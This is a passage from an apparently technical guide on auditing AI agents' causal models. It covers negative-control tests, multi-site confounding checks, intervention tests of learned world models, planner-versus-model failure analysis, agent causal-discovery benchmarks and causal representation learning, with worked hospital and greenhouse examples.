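| Mild symptoms on arrival | 64.5% | 23.0% | +41.5 |

An auditor who assumed that nothing hidden linked treatment and survival would have to abandon that model or find another explanation for the second row.

### From detecting bias to correcting it

The drug's real effect is −15 points, but subtracting the second difference from the first gives +0.7. Subtraction works only if the hidden cause distorts both comparisons equally, and Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) warn in *Negative controls* that researchers cannot generally assume this.

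They describe a better correction, the control outcome calibration approach. It assumes that once you know whether a patient would survive with the drug, knowing which treatment the patient received provides no further information about the control outcome, which here is having mild symptoms on arrival. Among treated patients, 80% of the survivors and 20% of those who died had mild symptoms. Among untreated patients, 23.0% had mild symptoms. If the same rates hold for them, the share s who would have survived with the drug satisfies 0.8s + 0.2(1 − s) = 0.230, so s is 4.9%. Treated patients were 29% of the total and 74.1% of them survived, so the share of all patients who would survive with the drug is 0.29 × 0.741 + 0.71 × 0.049 = 0.25, which is correct.

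The same method fails for survival without the drug. Among untreated patients, 26.5% of the survivors and 21.3% of those who died had mild symptoms. No weighted average of these rates can equal the 64.5% observed among treated patients, and the formula gives a survival rate of 265%. The assumption held for survival with the drug because resistance alone decides it, but survival without the drug depends partly on chance. The failure is obvious here because the answer is impossible, but a milder violation could have produced a believable wrong number.

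Measurement error is a further problem, so *Negative control exposure studies in the presence of measurement error* advises against using a negative control to adjust an estimate and recommends treating the control as one piece of evidence among several. In another approach, researchers calculate an apparent effect for each of dozens of controls, fit a normal distribution to the results, and test whether the effect of interest stands out from that distribution instead of from zero. According to Bots and colleagues, this reduces false alarms but makes real effects easier to miss, and it works only if the controls represent the biases that affect the main result.

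Penning de Vries and Groenwold explain that a biased control does not necessarily imply confounding. If doctors had treated patients at random, but staff had recorded the arrival symptoms afterwards and tended to describe treated patients as mild cases, the control would look biased even though the survival figures were sound. They also explain that opposing biases can hide confounding. In the example, where treatment was not random, the treated and untreated groups would match if staff had changed "mild" to "severe" in 64% of the treated patients' files that should have said "mild".

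A finite sample also cannot prove that a control has no bias, and a small bias in the control can accompany a large bias in the main result. If symptoms were mild for 52% of resistant patients and 48% of the others, the share with mild symptoms would differ by only 2.8 points between treated and untreated patients, but the survival comparison would still be wrong by 57 points.

### Comparing several sites

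Records from several places can reveal hidden confounding without a control variable. Karlsson and Krijthe (2022), in *Detecting Hidden Confounding In Observational Data Using Multiple Environments*, consider hospitals that record the same treatment T, outcome Y and known confounders X. They assume independent mechanisms, which means that the way a hospital chooses treatments provides no information about how its patients respond to them, or about how common any hidden cause is there. For two patients i and j in the same hospital, their test is whether

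Y_i is independent of T_j, given T_i, X_i and X_j.

Suppose 10% of patients are resistant in half the hospitals and 50% in the other half, and doctors everywhere follow the rule from the invented example. Take a treated patient in a hospital of unknown type. If another patient there was also treated, the hospital probably has many resistant patients, and the first patient's chance of survival is 85%. If the other patient was untreated, that chance is 75%. If resistance did not influence who received the drug, the other patient's treatment would not change the first patient's chance of survival.

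Each run of the test uses one pair of patients from every hospital, so its sample size is the number of hospitals, and it needs many of them. Combining the results from many pairs helps. In their later paper, Karlsson and Krijthe instead fit one model of treatment and one of outcome in each hospital, and check whether the two models' coefficients vary together across hospitals. This method detected confounding more often in experiments based on records of American twins, but it raised false alarms when the models had the wrong mathematical form.

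Both methods need the treatment policy or the frequency of the hidden cause to differ between sites. If the mechanisms are not independent, the methods can indicate hidden confounding when there is none. Karlsson and Krijthe therefore interpret a positive result as evidence of hidden confounding, dependent mechanisms or both. They interpret a negative result as the absence of hidden confounding, but with few sites the test may have been too weak to detect it.

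The assumption fails in a case that auditors commonly face. If a developer tuned an agent separately for each greenhouse, the watering policy would depend on how plants there respond to water, so the two mechanisms would vary together even if there were no hidden variables. The test is better suited to records from before the tuning, when each site followed its own habits for unrelated reasons.

### Two routes to one estimate

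Some causal models let an analyst calculate the same effect in more than one way. Statisticians call such an effect overidentified, and an overidentification test checks whether the answers agree. Suppose the hospital's records include both blood pressure and a genetic test for resistance, and the auditor's graph implies that adjusting for either is enough. In the original example, both calculations give a survival rate of 25% if everyone takes the drug. If doctors had also seen the genetic results and treated every resistant patient with normal blood pressure, adjusting for blood pressure would give 35%, while adjusting for the genetic test would still give 25%. The disagreement would refute the graph, but would not by itself show which calculation was wrong.

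With real samples, the analyst calculates a confidence interval for the difference between the two estimates and checks whether it includes zero. Agreement is weak support for the causal model, because both estimates may share a bias. Estimates from different hospitals, or from records and a trial, may also differ because the effect itself differs between the two groups of patients. In simulations by Karlsson and Krijthe, a test that assumed the effect was the same across groups falsely detected confounding.

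### Putting the tests to an agent

An auditor can use tests on records to check their own model or any other proposed graph. To check the agent's model, the auditor must either recover it first or build the test into the agent's choices.

| Test | Run on records | Put to the agent | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied independences | Checks the auditor's graph | Checks a graph recovered from the agent's choices against data from the environment | The data do not rule out this graph or its equivalents |
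| An action that cannot affect an outcome | Checks the auditor's assumption that no hidden cause links action and outcome | Checks whether the agent expects the action to work | No sign of bias from causes that the control shares |
| An outcome no action can reach | Checks the same assumption | Checks whether the agent tries to influence the outcome | The same |
| Several sites | Checks the same assumption | Does not apply | No sign of hidden confounding, if there are enough sites and they differ enough |
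| Two routes to one estimate | Checks the auditor's graph | Checks whether one causal model fits the agent's beliefs | The beliefs are consistent, but may share an error |

*An action that cannot affect an outcome.* The greenhouse agent in "When an error in a causal model becomes dangerous" opened vents on dull days because staff used to open them on sunny ones. Suppose the control panel also has a switch connected to nothing, which staff used to turn on when the sun shone. If the agent gives up some reward to turn the switch on, it has mistaken an association for an effect. An auditor who can retrain a copy of the agent has an advantage over epidemiologists, because the auditor can add an imaginary switch to the training records, turned on whenever the sun was out. This guarantees that the switch does nothing and that it shares the suspected confounder.

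*An outcome no action can affect.* Suppose a hospital agent has learned from the records without blood pressure. The auditor offers it a reward of 1 if the patient's symptoms were mild on arrival, minus a penalty if it gives the drug. An agent with a correct model never gives the drug, because treatment can't change symptoms the patient already had on arrival. An agent that mistakes the association between the drug and mild symptoms for an effect expects the drug to raise its chance of the reward from 23.0% to 64.5%, so it gives the drug for any penalty up to 0.415. Like the switching method, this test assumes that the agent wants the reward and believes the terms.

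An agent may pass the test because it knows that drugs do not change the past, and still misread the survival figures. The auditor can make this shortcut harder to use by giving the outcome an uninformative name and not saying when the hospital measured it. People sometimes fail even the obvious version. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) describes the illusion of control, in which people who know they cannot influence the roll of a die behave as if they could.

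The closest published test of AI systems uses questions instead of rewards. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested three older language models on 1,000 lists of patients in which recovery was equally common with and without a treatment. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-4o-Mini rated the treatment's effectiveness at 76 on average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 41 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 33. GPT-4o-Mini never gave the correct answer of 0, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave it in 4.6% of cases and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 20.5%. The ratings were no lower when the diseases and drugs had invented names, so the models were not just recalling which medicines work.

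However, Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the models may avoid extreme answers on a scale. They included no effective treatments as positive controls. If a model rated an effective drug at 95 and a useless one at 40, its answers would still distinguish the two. An auditor should include an action known to work, because an agent that never pays for anything would pass every negative control.

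Newer studies also give reason to test how readily language models infer causes. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models drew much stronger causal conclusions from ambiguous stories than people did. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026), most models that had been told the causes of an event gave less weight than people did to possible unmentioned causes. This is reasonable when the description is complete, but the hospital's records omit the cause that matters.

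One test compares two ways of getting the same estimate from an agent. The auditor can use the switching method to learn what survival rate the hospital agent expects if everyone takes the drug, first for all patients and then separately for those with high and normal blood pressure. Suppose the agent expects 74% overall, 100% with high blood pressure and 1.6% with normal blood pressure. If it also believes that 24% of patients have high blood pressure and that the drug does not change this, the separate answers imply about 25% overall. No single causal model fits all these beliefs, and the auditor can discover this without knowing the drug's real effect.

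If the agent thought that giving everyone the drug would raise the share with high blood pressure to 74%, its beliefs would be consistent, and checking the two routes would not reveal the error. A bet on the blood pressure readings that nurses took before the prescription would reveal it, because the drug cannot have affected those readings.

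## Testing learned world models by intervention

An auditor who has a copy of a learned world model can easily run it twice from the same starting point with different actions to see what it predicts for each. To judge those predictions, the auditor also has to know what would really have happened, which requires the real system, an accurate simulator or a suitable recording.

### Changing one thing at a time

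The auditor starts the model in state s and runs it with action a, then starts it in s again and runs it with action a′. Everything else stays the same, including any random numbers the model draws, so a difference between the predictions can only come from the action. The auditor then does the same in the real system or the accurate simulator, and compares

predicted effect = f̂(s, a′) − f̂(s, a) with actual effect = f(s, a′) − f(s, a),

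where f̂ is the model's prediction and f the real outcome. Nobody can return a real greenhouse to exactly the same state, so there the auditor would choose between a and a′ at random on many similar occasions and compare the averages.

Ordinary prediction error can rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose a greenhouse will be at 19°C in an hour if the heater is on and 14°C if it is off.

| | Heater on | Heater off | Average error | Effect of the heater |
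|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real greenhouse | 19°C | 14°C | | 5°C |
| Model A | 17°C | 17°C | 2.5°C | 0°C |
| Model B | 22°C | 17°C | 3°C | 5°C |

Model A has the lower average error, but it is useless for deciding whether to turn the heater on.

An auditor can check whether a world model responds to the actions it is given without knowing the real outcome. In *Was the Model Given the Right Action?*, Apon, Hasan and Rahman (2026) measure how much a model's predicted images change when its input actions are replaced with those from another recording, and divide this by the change that a new random seed produces. A ratio near 1 means that changing the actions affects the images no more than changing the seed. Navigation World Models (NWM), a network that predicts what a moving robot's camera will see, scored 2.25 on outdoor recordings like those it had trained on, and 0.90 on indoor recordings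 from a dataset it had not trained on. A model with a high ratio responds to actions, but its responses may still be wrong. Testing it with actions that should have no effect, such as using the disconnected switch in "Tests that can show a causal model to be wrong", can catch some of those errors.

An auditor should test rare actions as often as common ones. Rare actions contribute little to a model's average error, but a planner compares all the available actions and picks the one with the highest predicted success rate. Suppose one action makes up 99.9% of a robot's records, and the model correctly predicts that it succeeds 60% of the time. Nine other actions make up the rest. Each succeeds half the time, but the model's estimate for each is equally likely to be 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low. The average error is only 0.0002, but there is a 99.8% chance that the model overrates at least one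 of the nine. The planner will then choose an action with a predicted success rate of 70% and a true rate of 50%. Apon and colleagues cite WorldEcho, a 2026 benchmark showing that robot world models can fail on action sequences unlike those an expert would choose.

### Making a car repeat its recorded path

Developers want to train self-driving cars inside learned traffic models, which predict how all the vehicles in a scene will move. Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2025) asked in *Beyond Simulation* whether models that score well in a public traffic simulation contest are suitable for this. The contest's realism score combines nine measures, including speed, distance to the nearest object and collisions. In the standard test, the model moves every vehicle, including the main car, the one a developer would want to train.

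Schofield and colleagues took the main car out of the model's control and made it repeat its recorded path. The result of this intervention can be checked because the recording also shows how the other drivers behaved around that path. In one scene, the model sent the main car through a junction without slowing when it controlled everything, but in the recording the car had stopped for a yellow light. When Schofield and colleagues replayed the stop, the simulated car behind did not react and drove into the main car, so a driving policy trained in this model would learn that stopping at yellow lights causes crashes.

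The study ran three models on 4,393 scenes and counted the scenes where forced replay lowered the realism score by more than 0.05, with or without the main car included in the score.

| Model | Standard realism score | Scenes where replay lowered realism |
|---|---|---|
| TrafficBots V1.5 | 0.662 | 16.7% |
| GUMP | 0.702 | 35.6% |
| SMART | 0.746 | 0.6% |

GUMP scored higher than TrafficBots on the standard measure but failed the replay test twice as often. SMART did best on both, so the failure is not universal among leading models. Schofield and colleagues attribute the difference to training. TrafficBots and GUMP trained on long sequences in which they moved every vehicle, so each simulated driver could rely on the others to cooperate. SMART trained to predict each step from recorded positions, which it did not control.

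A change to training supports this explanation. When each vehicle had a 10% chance of following its recorded path during training, TrafficBots' failure rate fell from 16.7% to 7.2%, while its standard score barely changed (0.655). The failure rate also depends on which vehicles are scored. The standard test leaves out some vehicles that influenced the main car. When Schofield and colleagues added them, the original TrafficBots' failure rate rose to 24.8%.

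In 6.4% of scenes, replay made the other vehicles more realistic by at least the same margin, which suggests the model had been driving the main car badly. The test covers only one intervention per scene, a path that a human driver chose, so passing it does not show that the simulated traffic would respond correctly to a learner that brakes or swerves in ways no human would.

### When the fault is in the test

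An auditor who finds a large gap between predicted and actual effects may blame the model for a mistake in the test. Apon and colleagues found such a mistake in the released code for NWM. The network takes movement commands as numbers, and the evaluation code prepared those numbers differently from the training code in three ways.

- *Direction.* The training code described each movement relative to the robot's current heading, and the evaluation code described it relative to the heading at the start. If a robot turned left and then drove straight on, the evaluation code would describe the second movement as leftward.
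- *Offset.* The training code subtracted a constant from every forward movement, and the evaluation code subtracted it only from the first.
- *Angles.* When the robot's total rotation passed half a turn, the evaluation code added or removed a full turn.

The two versions agree on the first movement, so a test with a single movement would not have revealed the problem. Apon and colleagues prepared the commands as in training and left the network unchanged. Across 150 recordings, the average difference between predicted and real images fell by 42%, from 0.240 to 0.139 on a learned measure of visual similarity. To check whether the predictions followed the commands, they generated five futures for each of 50 recordings, one from its own commands and four from other recordings' commands. The future from the recording's own commands was closest to the real final image in 15 cases with the original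 inputs and in 40 with the corrected ones. Guessing would give 10 on average.

Correcting only the offset increased the error because it left the most damaging problem, the mismatch in direction, uncorrected. With the full correction, one version of NWM fell from first to fourth place among five, and a rival went from slightly ahead of NWM to slightly behind it.

The audit does not show that the correction made any robot navigate better. NWM's planning code already prepared commands correctly, and in simulated buildings the corrected inputs did not measurably improve command following or route choice. The mistake may also be uncommon in this form. Apon and colleagues compared training and evaluation code in 26 public repositories and found five mismatches, only one of which might affect a model's evaluation.

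Incorrect inputs can lower a model's error. For example, doubling the commanded distance reduced the error of the driving model DrivingWorld. The direct way to check the inputs is to run both versions of the code on the same paths and compare the numbers. Random paths are enough to detect most differences. In one benchmark, they exposed 90 of the 91 pairs of programs that differed.

### When the model is right and the agent still fails

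Suppose the inputs are correct and the agent still performs badly. The fault could lie in its world model or in the way it uses the model to choose. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, divide the loss between the two:

total loss = (best possible result − result with the true model) + (result with the true model − actual result).

The first bracket is the loss due to the planner, because the same planner would lose that much even with a perfect model. The second is the loss due to the model, which can be negative if a wrong model happens to help a poor planner.

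Zhu and colleagues prove that records of an agent's behaviour cannot always distinguish errors in its world model from errors in its planner. For example, a delivery robot has three possible routes, but its planner compares only A and B. The model predicts 20 minutes for A and 30 for B, so the robot always takes A, and the trip takes 20 minutes as predicted. Another courier makes the same trip in 10 minutes. If the courier used B, the model is at fault because its prediction for B was wrong. If the courier used C, and the prediction for B is right, the planner is at fault because it never considered C. The robot's logs are identical in both cases, however long it drives, but one trip along B would show which is at fault. In the worst case, any estimate of the planner's share of the loss from such records is wrong by at least half the total loss. In 400 pairs of simulated cases built this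 way, the researchers identified the right cause 50.25% of the time without a targeted experiment and every time with one.

An auditor can also measure the planner's share of the failures directly by giving the agent a perfect model. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, did this with nine agents that take images and text. The tasks were crossing a frozen lake, navigating a building, handling objects with a robot arm and pushing boxes in the puzzle game Sokoban. At each step the agent could act or first try an action in an exact copy of the environment. With the copy available, average success fell for six of the nine agents, stayed the same for one and rose slightly for two. Llama-4-Maverick dropped from 35% to 27%, and GPT-5 rose from 47% to 48%.

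Agents that called the simulator more often had lower success rates, but this could be because they called it more on difficult tasks. Qian and colleagues therefore also required agents to simulate before acting, and average success fell in every task. They classified the failures with GPT-4o's help and attribute them mainly to repeated replanning, loops and misread simulations. Some agents may also have run out of steps, because in the procedure they describe, each simulation uses one of a limited number. The agents date from 2024 and 2025. GPT-5 did gain from the simulator on the frozen lake, where its success rose from 77% to 89%.

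| Failure | Example | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| The model is wrong | A simulated car drives into one that has stopped | With correct inputs, the predicted effect of an action differs from the actual effect |
| The agent uses a correct model badly | Agents do worse with an exact copy of the environment | Poor choices continue when the agent has a perfect model |
| The test is wrong | The evaluation code describes a forward movement as leftward | Predictions improve when the inputs match training, with the model unchanged |

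Checking the test first makes sense because the other two diagnoses depend on it. The belief-action gap in "Recovering an agent's causal model from its choices" is another case of poor use, although there the auditor had to infer the agent's beliefs from its activations.

### When to trust a prediction

A small error can be costly and a large one harmless, as "When an error in a causal model becomes dangerous" showed, so accuracy alone cannot tell an agent whether to act on a prediction. Zhu and colleagues propose a rule that compares the error with what the agent stands to gain. The agent departs from its default action only if

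S − B − ξ > 0,

where S is the estimated gain, B is a bound on the world model's error about that gain, and ξ allows for error in estimating S. With S = 0.10, B = 0.06 and ξ = 0.02, the agent makes the change. If B were 0.09, it would keep its default and gather more evidence. To set B, the researchers compare predicted and actual gains on earlier decisions and choose a bound that covers a required share of the errors.

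The guarantee limits how often the rule accepts a change that brings no benefit, as a share of all proposed changes. If the limit is 5% and the rule accepts one proposal in ten, up to half of the accepted changes could be useless or harmful. The guarantee also requires the calibration decisions to resemble later ones, which is doubtful after a distribution shift.

In small simulated worlds, the rule reduced harmful uses of the model from 5.10% to 0.30% of 11,520 requests. Halving the gain at stake roughly quadruples the evidence needed to verify it. Zhu and colleagues then tried the rule on language-model agents that call software tools. A second language model, acting as the world model, proposed a revision to each call and predicted its consequences. The table gives success rates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three public benchmarks.

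| When the agent accepts a revision | BFCL v4 | API-Bank | NexusRaven | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 69.1% | 65.0% | 56.3% | 63.5% |
| Always | 22.5% | 66.7% | 63.2% | 50.8% |
| Best competing rule (consistency) | 46.4% | 97.2% | 96.5% | 80.1% |
| Predicted gain, no allowance for error | 65.4% | 94.6% | 93.7% | 84.6% |
| Full rule | 78.1% | 98.6% | 98.1% | 91.6% |

Requiring a predicted gain before accepting a revision accounts for three quarters of the average improvement over never accepting revisions. The allowance for error matters most on BFCL v4, where an agent that accepted every predicted gain did worse than one that ignored the world model.

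### Agents that must find the causes themselves

An agent could correct a wrong causal model by running its own experiments. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can do this. In the benchmark's main task, the output of a production system such as a greenhouse or a data centre has dropped. The agent has about 25 controls and can run 15 experiments, each of which returns data on 400 units. Some controls act on the cause of the drop, some only relieve symptoms, and others are harmful or do nothing. The researchers assign these roles at random, so the agent cannot rely on what it knows about real greenhouses.

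The evaluator has access to the hidden causal model, so it can calculate the effect of any fix. A fix passes if it achieves at least 90% of the improvement from the best fix. For its answer to be accepted, the agent must also identify the signal that marks the cause, the misleading correlations and the direction of each effective control. Across 54 test worlds, the evaluator accepted 43% of GPT-6 Astra's answers, 32% of GPT-6.1 Sol's and 17% of Claude Opus 5.5's. The rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the models with downloadable weights were below 4%.

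A simple script that ranked the controls by their correlation with the output and then tested them found a working fix in 51% of worlds, compared with 53% for GPT-6 Astra. Choosing controls and doses at random worked in 13%. No agent found a fix in more than 6% of the worlds with two independent causes, or of those where a treatment helped one group and harmed another.

Because the evaluator can grade every experiment, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues could see where each investigation stopped. Claude Opus 5.5 tested an effective control in isolation in only 59% of worlds. The two GPT models did so in more than 90%, but about half of their investigations never tried a working fix, usually because they lacked the right dose or a second control. Agents that had tried a working fix recommended it 95% of the time, but only 55% of working fixes came with a correct causal account.

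Some failures had more to do with memory than with causal reasoning. Normally the agent saw only its latest result and its own notes, although it could also run code on the stored data. When GPT-6 Astra could see the full history, its acceptance rate rose to 56%, from 41% in its first run. Three runs of GPT-6.1 Sol on the same worlds gave 43%, 22% and 31%, so small differences between models are weak evidence that one is better.

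In *World Agent*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead have the language model keep a simulated world running as a story unfolds. In one example, a courier brings a card to a gate and hands it to a guard, who uses it to open the gate. A model that leaves out the handover can still end with an open gate. The benchmark therefore scores completed events separately from the relations between them, such as cause, order and timing. On nine stories that all eight models attempted, the best model, Qwen-3.8-Max, scored 0.813 for completion and 0.738 for relations. The others scored about 0.69 to 0.75 for completion and 0.51 to 0.63 for relations.

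The average pass rate on causal relations fell from 0.683, when the researchers supplied the objects and their capabilities, to 0.356, when they supplied only a map. Causal relations were the weakest part for all eight models only in this hardest version. In the middle version, where the models had to build the capabilities themselves, seven of the eight did worst at that. A missing handover could come from a wrong causal model or clumsy use of the tools, and the scores do not distinguish the two. The scores also depend on a language model's judgment of which events took place.

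A second part of the benchmark directly tests whether models can predict which features of the world will change and to what values, and a program checks the answers. With the rules written out and no feedback, the models scored between 0.24 and 0.72, where 1 is perfect. With only brief descriptions, no model scored above 0.15. The models could often tell which rules would apply but not what values would result. Most of the eight models were cheaper versions of their developers' models, so the scores may understate what the best current systems can do.

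### Does correct causal structure improve behaviour?

In *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, Song and Cai (2027) compared language-model agents that had different information about how the parts of their environment affect each other. They tested the agents on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and τ-bench, where agents handle requests from simulated customers of a shop and an airline. Their system, CausalCompose, learns a causal graph from the effects of past actions. It uses the graph to check an action's prerequisites and predict its consequences, then compares the prediction with the result.

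| Information given to the agent | ALFWorld | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world model | 41.8% | 38.1% | 18.2% |
| World model without a causal graph | 37.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| True causal graph | 42.5% | 52.4% | 23.8% |
| CausalCompose | 49.6% | 54.9% | 39.1% |

On ALFWorld's 134 tasks, using the true graph led to one more success than using no world model. On the retail tasks, the success rate was 38.1% without a world model and 52.4% with the true graph. These rates match 8 and 11 successes out of 21, so if there were 21 tasks, the difference was three successes. Song and Cai give no confidence intervals for these results.

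CausalCompose succeeded more often than an agent given the true graph. A learned graph cannot be more accurate than the true one, so the extra successes must come from how the system uses its graph. When Song and Cai highlighted the agent's current goal in τ-bench, success with the same true graph rose from 45% to 75%. They do not report the effect of highlighting the goal for an agent without a graph, so some of this gain may have nothing to do with causal knowledge.

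Their simulations show a much clearer benefit for prediction. As they increased hidden confounding from none to its maximum, the squared error of a model trained on observed sequences rose from 0.043 to 16.3, while the error of a model with the correct causal structure stayed at 0.040.

*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell, 2026) reports a different result for agents that share an environment, for example when they open doors in sequence or pass each other in a corridor. An agent's hidden intentions can confound the records, so Ghosh and colleagues replaced a share σ of the expert actions with random ones. They then trained some world models with a causal graph and others without one. The graph was learned from the data and controlled how much weight each input received.

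Across 1,240 trained models, those with better graphs also predicted better when the agents followed unfamiliar policies, because more random actions (a higher σ) made the graph easier to learn and the predictions more accurate. Among models trained at the same σ, the association disappeared. When the models could observe the whole state, those without a graph predicted just as well as those with one.

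The two studies are compatible because their models without a graph were trained on different data. In Song and Cai's simulations, that model was trained only on confounded sequences. In the multi-agent study, it was trained on partly randomised actions, so a graph added little when the whole state was also visible.

A graph limited errors when the models saw only part of the state or when the layout changed, because it reduced their reliance on misleading inputs. A corrupted graph was worse than none, increasingly so as σ rose. For an auditor, randomised actions are therefore the first thing to ask for, and a graph is worth adding only after it has passed its own tests.

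Randomisation also has drawbacks. Ghosh and colleagues' error bound implies that the number of recorded runs needed grows in proportion to 1/σⁿ for n agents, so with σ = 0.1 each additional agent requires ten times as many. The models also transferred less well to altered environments when σ was very high. A random action that is harmless in a simulator can cause an accident on a road or in a hospital, so Ghosh and colleagues advise against uniform randomisation outside simulation unless a separate safety system is in place.

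## When the causal variables must themselves be learned

Epidemiologists draw causal graphs using variables that someone has already chosen to record, such as blood pressure or smoking. A robot's camera records only pixels, and it makes little sense to say that one pixel causes another. An agent that learns from pictures or text therefore has to work out which features of its input are the causes before it can learn what they do. Causal representation learning is the study of how to recover these hidden variables together with the graph that connects them.

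Varıcı, Acartürk and colleagues (2024), in *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning*, consider hidden variables Z₁ to Zₙ that influence one another according to an unknown causal graph. An unknown mixing function g turns them into the data, X = g(Z), and the learner sees only X. In a greenhouse, Z might consist of the vent opening and the position of a shade, and X would be a camera's picture. The mixing function must be invertible, meaning two different settings never produce the same picture.

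A learner cannot know the variables' correct order or units, so theorems guarantee less than exact recovery. The usual goal is identifiability up to relabelling and rescaling, which means that each learned variable matches one true variable, though the order and scale may differ. Some theorems also allow nonlinear changes of scale, as when a learner finds the logarithm of a brightness. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) describes a weaker standard, which requires only the right groups of variables. A learner could meet this standard by separating a red block's variables from a blue block's, without separating the red block's position from its speed.

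### Why pictures alone are not enough

Suppose the vent opening V and the shade position S vary independently, and each has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Now define

A = (V + S)/√2 and B = (S − V)/√2.

A and B are also independent and normal, with the same mean and standard deviation. On a graph of V against S the data form a round cloud, and changing to A and B only rotates it. A model can start from A and B, calculate V = (A − B)/√2 and S = (A + B)/√2, and draw the picture from those. It produces exactly the same distribution of pictures as the true model, so the learner can't tell the two models apart by collecting more pictures.

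The difference between the models shows when something changes. If the vent jams at its average position, V stays at 0 and the shade moves as before. In the wrong model, the previously unrelated variables A and B become equal in every picture. An agent's plan to set A to 2 and leave B alone would actually be a plan to move both the vent and the shade by 1.41.

If the variables are independent but not normally distributed, and the mixing is linear, a standard method called independent component analysis can recover them. Varıcı and colleagues cite proofs by Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) and Locatello and colleagues (2019) that, for general mixing functions, even independent variables can't be identified without further assumptions or other kinds of data.

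### What restores identifiability

An intervention on each variable can break the tie. Suppose somebody opens the vents wider, by 2 standard deviations on average, and takes a second set of pictures. A classifier learns to tell the new pictures from an equal number of ordinary ones. For the best possible classifier, the logarithm of the odds that a picture is new is

V²/2 − (V − 2)²/2 = 2V − 2.

The mixing function cancels out because it distorts both sets in the same way. The classifier's output is the vent opening on a different scale, and a third set of pictures, with the shade moved, gives the shade position by the same method. If a learner has the information that each intervention moved only one variable, it can now reject A and B, since opening the vent changes both.

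Several views of the same scene also help a learner identify the causal variables. If a camera and a second sensor share only some of their causes, the learner can look for the information common to both. Time order helps too, especially when the records show which variable somebody changed at each step. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) also describes work that uses pairs of observations from before and after an intervention, with all random influences held the same.

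The number of interventions a learner needs depends on what it can assume. One per variable is enough if the hidden variables are linearly related with normally distributed noise. For almost arbitrary relations, Varıcı and colleagues prove that two different interventions per variable are enough when the learner also has data collected without interventions, even if it does not know which two had the same target. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) allows interventions that affect several variables at once, provided that the mechanisms change enough between datasets, but a learned variable may still be a mixture of the true one and some of its causes.

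### One theorem and its assumptions

In *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) prove a theorem for the one-intervention case under five assumptions.

- The data are X = f(Z), where f is differentiable and invertible on the data.
- Each hidden variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus independent normal noise, and the graph has no loops.
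- Each dataset after the ordinary one comes from an intervention on a single variable.
- Every hidden variable is the target of at least one intervention.
- Every intervention is perfect: it cuts the target off from its causes and draws its value from a new normal distribution.

Any two models that meet these assumptions and produce the same datasets have the same number of hidden variables and differ only in how those variables are labeled and scaled. Apart from those labels and scales, the data therefore determine the graph, the mixing function and the target of each intervention. The learner has to know which dataset was collected without an intervention, but not which variables the interventions targeted.

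| Assumption | What happens without it | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Invertible mixing | Different situations look the same | Whether a network can predict the true causes from the data, where somebody knows them |
| Linear relations, normal noise | The theorem is false for arbitrary noise | Nothing from ordinary data alone, and something from interventions |
| One target per intervention | Learned variables can be mixtures | How the equipment works, if the auditor ran the intervention |
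| Every variable covered | Identifiability fails even for linear mixing | Only whether the known variables are covered |
| Perfect interventions | The data reveal at most which variables are upstream of which | Whether the experimenter set the target at random, regardless of its causes |

Ordinary data cannot test the second assumption because a flexible mixing function can turn normal variables into almost any distribution of pictures. Data from interventions allow a test because the assumptions imply a particular formula for the log-odds that a picture came from a given intervention rather than from ordinary data. Buchholz and colleagues build this formula into their classifier. An auditor could train a second classifier without it and compare the two on new pictures. If the unrestricted classifier were clearly better at separating intervention pictures from ordinary ones, either an assumption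 would be wrong or the restricted classifier would have trained badly.

Perfect interventions are a demanding requirement. Suppose one intervention raises the average vent opening, V, by 2 and another raises the average shade position, S, by 2, and the auditor does not know whether either would have cut a causal link. A model with the variables V and W = V + S, in which V causes W, also fits these results. In that model, the first intervention raises V by 2, which raises W by 2, and the second raises W's own noise by 2 and leaves V unchanged. Buchholz and colleagues prove that if all the interventions change only the noise in this way, any causal graph is compatible with the data. Holding a variable at one fixed value, the textbook do(X = x), does not meet the theorem's requirements either, because the experimenter has to set the variable to random values.

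### The optical experiment

Researchers usually test these methods on synthetic data that they generate to fit their own assumptions. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) tested them on a real system, a tunnel with a coloured light at one end, a camera at the other and two rotating polarising filters between them. The five causes are the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters. A computer sets all five, so the researchers know the true value of each. They also trained a small network to imitate the camera without its noise, and used the network to make a synthetic copy of the data from the same inputs.

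They tested one method from each of three families. The contrastive method, Buchholz and colleagues' classifier, received 10,000 images from ordinary conditions and 10,000 from an intervention on each input. The multiview method compares the images with readings from other sensors. The third method, CITRIS, learns from a sequence of images and a record of which input changed at each step.

| Method and measure | Real data | Synthetic copy | Perfect score |
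|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive: correlation with the true inputs | 0.285 | 0.891 | 1 |
| Contrastive: errors in the graph | 7.6 | 2.0 | 0 |
| CITRIS: average match with the right input (R²) | 0.092 | 0.120 | 1 |
| CITRIS: strongest match with a wrong input (R²) | 0.620 | 0.636 | 0 |

The graph error counts missing and extra arrows, and a reversed arrow counts twice. On the real data, the contrastive method returned very different graphs from its five random starting points. The multiview method succeeded once, recovering the three colours from the images and a set of light and current sensors. This case broke one of the method's assumptions, because different colour settings could give similar sensor readings. The method failed on the filter angles, although the second view in those tests was a sensor whose reading was almost exactly the angle.

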